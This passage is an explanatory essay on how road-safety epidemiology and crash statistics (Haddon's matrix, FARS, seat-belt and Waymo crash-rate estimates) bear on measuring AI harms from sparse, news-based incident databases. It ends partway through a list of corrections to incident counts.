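# Learning from Harm Data When AI Changes Quickly: Lessons from Crash Statistics and Epidemiology

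## How did studying crashes make roads safer?

Harm data are records of the deaths, injuries and losses that a technology causes. Road safety is one of the fields that have used them most. In the United States, deaths per mile travelled among people in cars, pickup trucks, SUVs and vans fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012, according to Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Demographic changes caused some of that fall, but much of it came from changes to vehicles and roads that people chose and tested by recording crashes and comparing the counts with the amount of driving.

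People could try to learn in the same way from the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes, but AI systems, their uses and the methods of attacking them may all change before there is enough harm data to learn much from. How serious this problem is depends on what the road safety method needs to work.

### Injury as a kind of disease

For centuries, people saw injuries as "accidents", "acts of God" or the result of malice, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. William Haddon recalled in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that the researchers who did study injuries mostly wanted to know what was wrong with the people who caused them.

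Hugh De Haven survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War, while other men died in much milder ones, and he wanted to know why. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of between 50 and 150 feet. Ignoring air resistance, such falls end at roughly 40 to 65 miles per hour, the speed of a car on a main road. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and needed only a day in hospital.

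What mattered was how the body stopped. If it slows evenly from speed *v* over a distance *d*, its deceleration is *v*²/2*d*. A surface that gives way by six inches therefore produces a twelfth of the force of a surface that gives way by half an inch. De Haven concluded that people could survive most of the crashes that were killing them, provided somebody designed the inside of the vehicle with the impact in mind. (How much force a body can take is a subject in itself, and road designers later built on it directly.)

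In 1949, John Gordon published a paper that applied epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in a population and why, to accidents. He pointed out that injuries, much like infections, have seasons and long-term trends, and differ between town and country and between rich and poor. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, a review of ideas about injury, recounts that he compared a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe with a nightclub fire, and that the deaths in both were concentrated at the start. He also borrowed the epidemiologist's three-part scheme of host (the person who falls ill), agent (the germ) and environment.

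But Gordon misidentified the agent of injury, the counterpart of the germ in disease. He thought it was an object such as a loose board or a glass door. Haddon objected that an agent, in the strict sense, is something without which that particular damage cannot happen, and people can break their legs without loose boards. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson identified the agent as energy, which can be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached the same conclusion independently about three months later. The definition has to be extended for a few cases, because drowning and cyanide block the body's normal exchange of energy and frostbite comes from a lack of heat.

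On this view a moving car is to a crash injury what a mosquito is to malaria. It carries the agent. This sounds like a point about words, but it had practical consequences. Most crash injuries pass through one event, the transfer of mechanical energy to a body, so anything that prevents, slows or spreads out that transfer can prevent the injury, whatever started the crash. (Burns from a fuel fire are an exception, since the agent there is heat.)

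Haddon, a physician, was well placed to act on the idea because he became the first head of the federal bureau that is now NHTSA in 1966. Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues note in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* that many people consider him the father of modern injury epidemiology.

### One crash in twelve cells

Haddon's best-known tool is a table, now called the Haddon matrix, that sorts the causes of an injury and the ways to prevent it by phase and by factor. The phases are before, during and after the event. The factors are the person, the vehicle that carries the energy, and the environment, which many users split into physical and social.

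Suppose a man drives home at night after drinking, misses a bend on a country road and hits a utility pole. The table below sorts the factors that affect his chances. Most entries come from *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a teaching sheet from the Iowa Department of Transportation.

| | Person | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Alcohol, tiredness, eyesight, experience | Speed, brakes, tyres, electronic stability control | Sharpness of the bend, lighting, lane markings, rumble strips | Drink-driving laws and their enforcement, speed limits, attitudes to drinking |
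| During the crash | Whether he wears his seat belt | Crush resistance, air bag, a steering column that gives way | The rigid pole close to the road, or a guard rail in front of it | Seat belt laws |
| After the crash | His age and general health | A fuel tank that resists fire, automatic crash notification | Distance to a trauma centre, ambulances and their crews | Money for emergency care, training of ambulance crews |

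A police report would probably blame the driver, which would be correct but incomplete. Correcting the driver's behavior addresses only the top-left cell, and arguably a second, since he has to fasten his seat belt. The other cells are for carmakers, road engineers, legislators and hospitals to address.

Several of those cells were nearly empty when Haddon reviewed them in the late 1960s. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, he complained that carmakers had spent seventy years building steering shafts that pointed at the driver's chest. Some guard rails had ends that pierced cars. In the bottom row, a survey of 133 cities and towns had found that fewer than 60 percent specified what first aid equipment an ambulance should carry.

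Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, argued that countermeasures should be prioritised by how much injury they prevent, rather than by how large a cause they address. Alcohol was a very large cause. They cited studies in which half to three quarters of the drivers who apparently caused their own fatal crash had been drinking. But an air bag or a well-designed guard rail works for the drunk driver, the novice and the driver whose tyre has burst. They also preferred what Haddon called passive measures, which protect people without any action on their part. For example, purifying the water supply is passive, unlike telling everyone to boil their water.

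The evidence at the time supported them. In one trial, researchers showed professionally made seat belt advertisements to the households on one of two television cables in the same community, and belt use did not rise. Reminder buzzers in 1972 cars did no better. Later evidence showed that active measures, which rely on people changing their behaviour, can work. The steepest rise in lives saved in Kahane's figures, from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, came when US states passed laws requiring people to buckle the belts already fitted in their cars. That change in behaviour took a law, though, which belongs in a different cell from the driver.

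### Ten strategies

Haddon eventually found the matrix less satisfactory than his list of ten strategies, which he first published in 1970 and later extended to hazards of every kind. Most of the examples are his.

1. Do not create the hazard at all (stop making thalidomide).
2. Create less of it (lower the speed of vehicles).
3. Keep an existing hazard from getting loose (bolt the roof of a mine).
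4. Slow its release or spread it out (brakes).
5. Keep the hazard and people apart in time or space (a walkway over the road).
6. Put a physical barrier between them (a childproof cap on a bottle of poison).
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities (roadside poles that break away when a car hits them).
8. Make people or structures more resistant (vaccines, earthquake-proof buildings).
9. Start to counter the damage at once (free trapped miners).
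10. Repair and rehabilitate (surgery, physical therapy).

In the example of the man and the pole, a lower speed limit is strategy two, a guard rail is six, and a pole that snaps is seven. Haddon warned that the list helps people think of options but gives no formula for choosing among them. Several of the strategies are very useful because they work without a full understanding of the causes. Pasteurisation, for example, protects milk drinkers even when nobody knows which germ was in the milk.

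### The learning cycle

The matrix and the list generate candidates. Finding out which ones work, and how well, takes data, and the procedure for getting them comes down to five steps:

1. Record harmful events.
2. Measure exposure.
3. Estimate harm rates and find the factors that raise or lower them.
4. Introduce a countermeasure.
5. Measure again.

The first three steps rely on what public health calls surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data on harm in a population. Baker and Haddon describe an early example for consumer products. Every evening, 119 US emergency rooms entered the day's product-related injuries into a simple device, and a central agency collected the data overnight by telephone line.

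The central record of road deaths in the United States is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which has covered every fatal crash since 1975. For each death, including those of pedestrians and truck drivers, it holds data about the person, the crash and the vehicle. By early 2004 it contained 1,241,796 deaths for the years 1975 to 2002, according to *SAS Programs Used to Estimate Lives Saved by the FMVSS*, a technical appendix from NHTSA. Since 1987 a supplementary file has added the causes of death from death certificates. FARS excludes nonfatal crashes, which NHTSA has covered since 1979 by investigating a sample of police-reported crashes in detail.

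Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which for roads is usually measured in miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, so it accounts for changes in how much people drive. According to Kahane's figures, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks in 1960 over 662 billion vehicle miles, or 4.26 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2012, 21,696 died over 2,653 billion miles, or 0.82 per 100 million. Americans were driving four times as far by then, so the number of deaths fell by only 23 percent even though the rate fell by 81 percent.

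Rates and risk factors then guide the choice of countermeasure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that Haddon once led, began its own crash tests in 1995. It based each new test on research into which kinds of crash were killing and injuring the most people.

The last step is easy to skip, but steering columns show why it matters. In the late 1960s Haddon cited a preliminary university estimate that columns designed to absorb energy were cutting drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 percent. NHTSA later analysed crash records and estimated that the columns reduced driver deaths in frontal crashes by 12.1 percent. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the first includes injuries and the second covers only deaths in one type of crash. Even so, anyone who relied on the first estimate would probably have badly underestimated how much remained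 to be done.

### How much does a seat belt help?

FARS is hard to use for evaluating seat belts because it contains only crashes in which somebody died. If a crash involved one vehicle with a lone driver, it is in the file only because that driver died, belted or not, so researchers can't calculate survival rates from these records. Comparing deaths per mile doesn't work either, because nobody records how many miles people drive with and without belts, and people who buckle up may well drive more carefully.

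Leonard Evans devised the double-pair comparison to get around this problem, and applied it to cars of model year 1974 or later in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (1986). The method uses a second person in the same car as a stand-in for exposure. Here is the calculation with invented round numbers. In both rows, the front passenger wears no belt.

| | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
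|---|---|---|---|
| Driver wears a belt | 120 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Driver wears no belt | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1.05 |

The passengers are alike in both rows, so their deaths indicate how many crashes there were and how severe they were. In the second row, unbelted drivers died 1.05 times as often as their passengers. If the drivers in the first row had also been unbelted, we would expect about 1.05 × 200 = 210 of them to have died, but only 120 did. The relative risk is 0.60 ÷ 1.05 = 0.57, so wearing a belt cut a driver's risk of death by 43 percent.

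The invented numbers give 43 percent to match Evans's real result. He obtained 46 essentially independent estimates by varying the age, seat and belt use of the other occupant, and the pooled estimate for lap-and-shoulder belts in front seats was 43 percent, plus or minus 3. For lap belts in rear seats, the same method gave a much less precise estimate of 18 percent, plus or minus 9. NHTSA has since also used the method for back-seat belts, with people in the front seat as the control group.

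The method works only if a passenger's chances in a given crash are the same whether or not the driver wears a belt. Age and sex affect who survives, so careless pairing of drivers and passengers can distort the result. On the related question of which seat is safest, *Overview of traffic fatalities* describes a study that kept only cars whose driver and passenger were the same sex and within three years of each other in age. Belt records are also unreliable, because survivors may falsely tell the police they were wearing a belt, which makes belts look more effective than they are. NHTSA lowers its estimates to allow for this over-reporting, and since the 1980s it has estimated that belts reduce risk by about 45 percent for car drivers and 60 percent for drivers of light trucks and vans.

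### Lives saved, and by what

Since 1975 NHTSA has published 82 evaluations of individual vehicle technologies or standards, each estimating the effect of adding a technology to vehicles that already had the earlier ones. Kahane combined these estimates in sequence. For every 1,000 drivers killed in head-on collisions with other vehicles, in cars built to the standard of 1960, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Three-point belts, if everyone had worn them, would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510. Air bags would have cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381.

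Kahane's model works backwards from actual deaths in FARS. It removes the technologies one at a time, newest first, and calculates how many more people would have died. If FARS records 381 deaths among belted drivers of modern cars in such crashes, the model estimates that another 619 survived who would have died without the technologies.

The total from 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the lives saved in 2012. That share depends partly on the order in which the analysis removes the technologies, because a different order would divide the same total differently. NHTSA's official figure for lives that belts saved directly in 2012 is 12,174.

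NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* reports that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The announcement gives federal standards too much credit by attributing all of these to them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates manufacturers' voluntary changes from required ones and attributes 63 percent of the net benefits to the requirements. Over the 52 years, total costs were a little over $1 trillion and benefits were $17.3 trillion, including the value of preventing losses in quality of life.

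Prevented deaths can't be observed, so all these totals of lives saved assume that the same people would have driven the same miles on the same roads in less safe cars. If people would have driven those cars more carefully, the true number is lower. I doubt any plausible amount of extra care would cancel the whole effect, because the measured effect of seat belts alone is so large.

Better vehicles and more belt use account for only about half of the fall in risk. Kahane estimates that they cut the risk of death by 56 percent between 1960 and 2012, and that all other factors together cut it by 57 percent. (The two cuts left 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, of the original risk, which is the 81 percent fall.) The other factors include the interstate highways, guard rails, campaigns and laws against drunk driving, faster ambulances and better surgery. They also include changes that no safety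 programme caused, such as a smaller share of young drivers, more driving by women, who have fewer fatal crashes, and a move from the countryside to cities. Most of the decline from these other factors came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers were growing out of their most dangerous driving years. A falling harm rate is therefore weak evidence that any particular countermeasure works, which is why evaluations of single technologies matter so much.

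### What the cycle assumes

The cycle needs many events. More than 20,000 people a year died on American roads in cars and light trucks alone, and even that sometimes provided too little data. When NHTSA made an earlier version of its estimate in 2004, electronic stability control and curtain air bags were already on sale, but the agency had to leave them out because vehicles with them had not yet been in enough crashes to analyse.

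Studying crashes depends on events that people can see. A fatal crash is hard to overlook because it leaves a body, a wreck and a police report. The data are worse for less visible facts, such as whether a survivor was wearing a seat belt. Baker and Haddon noted that investigators seldom looked for failures of steering, tyres or brakes, so the statistics may have understated how common those failures were.

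It also works only if what was measured has changed little by the time the result is used. Car models change every year, but human bodies and the laws of motion do not, and old cars are replaced slowly. When NHTSA rechecked its key estimates on later vehicles, the effectiveness of seat belts, air bags and stability control had remained quite stable, so a percentage from the 1980s could still guide decisions decades later.

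This approach also assumes that nobody is working against the countermeasure. A utility pole stays where it is after engineers put a guard rail in front of it. Drivers do adapt a little. Most people found ways to get around the seat belt buzzers of 1972, but they did it to stop the noise, not to cause crashes.

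## How many incidents does it take to know a harm rate?

Even nationwide US crash records sometimes contained too little data to evaluate a new technology. A company with a new AI system usually has much less data, and often no recorded harm at all. We can calculate quite exactly what can be inferred from a record with no harm, and how many incidents it takes to estimate a harm rate precisely.

### What a clean record proves

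Suppose a driverless car has a fixed probability *F* of killing someone in each mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, so its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ.

Now suppose the car does get through *n* miles, and we want to rule out a true rate as high as *F*. If the rate were that high, such a long clean record would be a piece of luck with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. By convention, researchers rule out *F* once that probability falls to 5 percent, and they call this 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level *C*, the condition is (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, and taking logarithms gives the zero-event bound:

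*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, the formula therefore simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*F*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that the death rate per mile is below 3/*n*. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3 percent.

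*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving, to show the same for injuries.

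Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

The bound also holds only if the miles are independent, which they may not be. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a car to make a series of mistakes. They found that in some scenarios a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. A few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters, which a perfect record doesn't provide.

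### The error in a count

Once harmful events occur, researchers usually model their number with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average. If a fleet has *N* crashes, chance alone typically moves the count by about √*N*, so the relative error is √*N*/*N*, or 1/√*N*. The 95 percent margin is roughly twice as wide, at 1.96/√*N*.

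The table shows the margin for different numbers of deaths, and how many miles of driving it takes to reach each number at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Deaths counted | Margin of error | Miles of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | 917 million |
| 30 | ±36% | 2.8 billion |
| 100 | ±20% | 9.2 billion |
| 400 | ±10% | 37 billion |
| 10,000 | ±2% | 917 billion |

The formula is rough below about 30 events. For 10 deaths, the exact interval runs from 52 percent below the estimate to 84 percent above it. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many events. Human drivers in the United States cover the distance in the last row in under four months, which is why NHTSA can measure changes in the death rate that are too small for a company with a test fleet to measure.

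Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate that estimating a driverless fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive.

They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. If its true rate was 20 percent lower, it would need about 5 billion miles, and even then it would pass the test only half the time. Raising its chance of passing (the test's power) to 80 percent would take more than 11 billion miles. If its true rate was only 5 percent lower, the same chance of passing would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need other methods such as simulation and accelerated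 testing.

All these distances depend heavily on the size of the improvement. A fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers would need a little under 600 million miles for the same 80 percent power. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because their approximation breaks down when deaths are very few.

### How long the wait is

The waiting time for *N* events is *N* divided by the number of events per month, which is the harm rate multiplied by the monthly exposure.

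The best current example is Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. Over those three months they averaged about 17 million miles a month, nine times as many as the imaginary fleet of 100 cars.

The next table gives Waymo's crashes so far, the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and the time the next 100 crashes would take at the current pace. The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

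| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Wait for 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 9 months |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 20 months |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 44 years |

The waits will shorten if the fleet grows but lengthen as the cars get safer. The estimates of these waits are also based on a constant harm rate, although Waymo keeps updating its software and pools the miles from every version.

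### What the record establishes about injuries

The estimate for injuries is fairly precise. With 183 crashes, the counting error is about 14 percent, so the true reduction is between 79 and 85 percent if the figure for human drivers is right.

Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's own rate well, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The exact interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent. A large improvement is therefore much easier to demonstrate than a small one, provided there has been enough driving for the harm to have shown up at the old rate.

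Results for a single city can rest on too little data to show how much safer the cars are. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so by the rule of three, the true reduction is at least 70 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of having no serious crashes.

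*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from IIHS, supports the overall result. It examined Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and found 64 crashes of the kind that people report to the police. That was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. The study's finer categories had too few crashes for precise estimates. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but the interval ran from 62 percent below to 269 percent above.

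### Choosing the human benchmark

These reductions are only as reliable as the human crash rates they are measured against. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, warn in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* against using national averages, partly because the units often don't match. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless company counts each of its own cars that crashes. Comparing that count with the number of crashes per mile makes driverless cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

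*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) is the source of Waymo's benchmark. The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Analysts then give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the injury crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. They don't adjust the rates for air bag or serious injury crashes this way, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

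Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the automated-car data instead of adjusting the human data. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from several companies, and kept only the 22 percent or so that a reasonable person might have reported. They estimated an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes for Waymo, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82 percent.

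The totals are similar, but the inputs differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Most of the gap probably arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, while the IIHS researchers used a wider urban area. The IIHS researchers also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is below the benchmark by either method, by 90 percent using Waymo's and 76 percent using theirs.

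Both benchmarks average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so beating them doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo, with nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because air bags go off in them too and Waymo's air bag crashes are down by a similar amount.

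### What it establishes about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. That doesn't establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, because the figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and because a national rate is a poor comparison for a taxi service on city streets. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

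The human data in the IIHS study allow a rough check. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about double the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

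Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones it has confirmed from police reports, so it has had between zero and three confirmed fatal crashes. Zero or one would be significantly fewer than six, but two or three would not. Even with one, the 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate would run from near zero to 93 percent of the human rate.

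The choice of benchmark could easily change these results. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the rate of fatal crash involvement was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays.

Waymo's cars probably kill people at a lower rate than human drivers do. They have 95 percent fewer serious crashes, they don't drink or get distracted, and the company designs them to keep to the speed limit. But this is an inference from less severe crashes and from how the cars work, and it is only now becoming possible to measure the death rate directly.

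### A chatbot with 500 million users

A popular chatbot accumulates exposure much faster. In an invented example, 500 million people each have one conversation with it every day, and one conversation in 100,000 causes a certain harm, such as somebody taking the wrong dose of a medicine. That would produce 5,000 cases on the first day, enough to estimate the rate to within 3 percent if somebody counted them all. A harm that occurs once in a billion conversations, about eleven times rarer per conversation than a road death is per mile, would still produce 96 cases in a little over six months.

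Most cases are never recognised and reported. Unlike a fatal crash, a wrong dose is taken at home, perhaps days after the conversation, and neither the patient nor the doctor may connect the two. The number of recorded cases is the harm rate times the exposure times the share of cases that somebody recognises and reports. Suppose the company receives 100 reports a day and knows only that between 1 and 10 percent of cases are reported. The true number of cases is then between 1,000 and 10,000 a day. After a year, the company would have 36,500 reports and a counting error of 1 percent, but the true number would still be uncertain by a factor of ten.

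Looking for the harm directly is also hard. Staff reading conversations at random would have to read about 10 million to find 100 harmful ones, and they might not recognise the harm from the text. An automatic filter could read every conversation, but if it caught 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the harmless ones, it would flag 4,500 real cases and 500,000 harmless conversations every day. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. For common harms, then, improving observation would help far more than waiting longer.

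### A harm expected once in 30 years

The other extreme is a harm that would occur about once in 30 years worldwide, such as a disaster with mass deaths that an AI system helped someone cause. Exposure here is measured in years of AI use by the whole world, so only one year of it accumulates each calendar year.

By the rule of three, it would take 90 years without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than once in 30 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 96 disasters, or almost 2,900 years at one disaster every 30 years. More users wouldn't solve this. If each conversation carries a tiny independent risk, more conversations would provide information faster only because a disaster would be expected sooner.

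A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the rate is low. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the true rate is one disaster in 10 years or one in 100 years. After five years without a disaster, the analyst should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 39 percent. If one disaster occurred in those five years, the 95 percent interval for the rate would run from about one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year.

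## What do today's AI incident records measure?

Road safety researchers could count deaths from police reports and death certificates. No equivalent record exists for AI harms, although a few laws require companies to report the most serious incidents to regulators. Researchers who want to know whether some kind of AI harm is becoming more common mostly turn to two public databases, both of which rely mainly on news reports.

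### Two databases built from news

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. As McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he took the idea from aviation, which records its failures and learns from them. He hoped that companies and governments would contribute, but few have. Instead, volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which events qualify and group the articles about each one. The database accepts both alleged harm and "near harm", so it mixes incidents with near misses.

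*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named people sent in 4,932 of those submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

With so few people involved, the count depends heavily on where they look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 109 entries the database gained between February and April 2026. He had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for events the database had missed, so the new entries included Croatian and Bulgarian scam videos from 2023 and 2024. A chart of entries by date added would show these videos as growth in 2026, while a chart by event date would show more harm in 2024 than it did a year earlier.

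The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, runs the other database, which is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is a much broader category than a near miss.

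By 12 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The hazards added that day included an Israeli company's unveiling of a cruise missile and a US central banker's warning about jobs. Two entries covered overlapping allegations that exam candidates in South Korea had cheated with smart glasses.

Duplicates are hard to avoid because the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to enter later articles as a new event. Lawsuits and investigations often produce news months afterwards. The OECD also switched from older machine learning techniques to language models in November 2024, and has been relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a jump in recorded incidents around that date may be due to the switch.

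### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harmful event has to pass before it enters either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, make a record of it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and its definition of an incident has to cover the event.

If half of the events that reach each of the six filters passed it, only one event in 64 would enter the database. If that share rose to 60 percent, perhaps because journalists had become more interested in AI, the number of entries would triple without any change in the amount of harm.

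Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Incident records will almost certainly include a fatal crash involving a driverless car or a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The people it harms may never learn why a bank turned them down, and the bank may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

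Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for harm to workers. The OECD monitor listed 600 such incidents in the United States over 19 months, and 35 percent of them were threats of future harm. Ledford used a stricter definition for the AI Incident Database and found only 57 incidents in the whole database. Many of the OECD's entries concerned arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had produced a lot of news, so their number is little evidence of whether AI harms actors more than, say, warehouse staff.

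### How counts can rise while the harm rate falls

As with the wrong medicine doses in the earlier example, the number of recorded incidents is exposure times the harm rate times the chance that an incident is recorded. In this invented chatbot example, all three change at once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
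| Cases of harm | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Chance of being recorded | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents tripled, actual cases doubled, and each conversation became half as dangerous. Someone who saw only the bottom row could not tell whether this had happened or the chatbot had become three times as dangerous while its use and news coverage stayed the same.

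The OECD partly allows for this by also showing incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events, and says this share has fallen. But the number of AI news events is a poor measure of exposure. The share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI use became no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which is useful for studying attention but can't give a harm rate.

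Driverless car crashes, which companies must report to NHTSA, are a real example of counts and rates moving in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property and injured nobody. They estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles.

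The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate, made by scaling up Waymo's miles using the average of two guesses at its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using either guess alone would put the 2025 crash rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

### Six phases of a harm

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to make use of news-based counts without calculating an exact rate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, and often did so by deciding which phase the epidemic was in. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI harms, including "endemic" for a harm that persists at a steady level.

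The table gives the meaning of each phase and the rule for assigning a month to it. The score is how many standard deviations a month's count is above or below the monthly average.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported an incident | No incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Low score, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Any score, rising |
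| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high | High score, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely | Middling score, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Low score, not rising |

(The rules overlap, since a month with a low and rising score fits both the second phase and the third.)

Before they apply the rules, Abraham and colleagues try to correct the counts in three ways:

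1. They allow for delays in reporting. For driverless cars, the average delay was 170 days, so they raise the counts for the latest six months to include incidents that nobody has reported yet. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting.
2. They divide by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.
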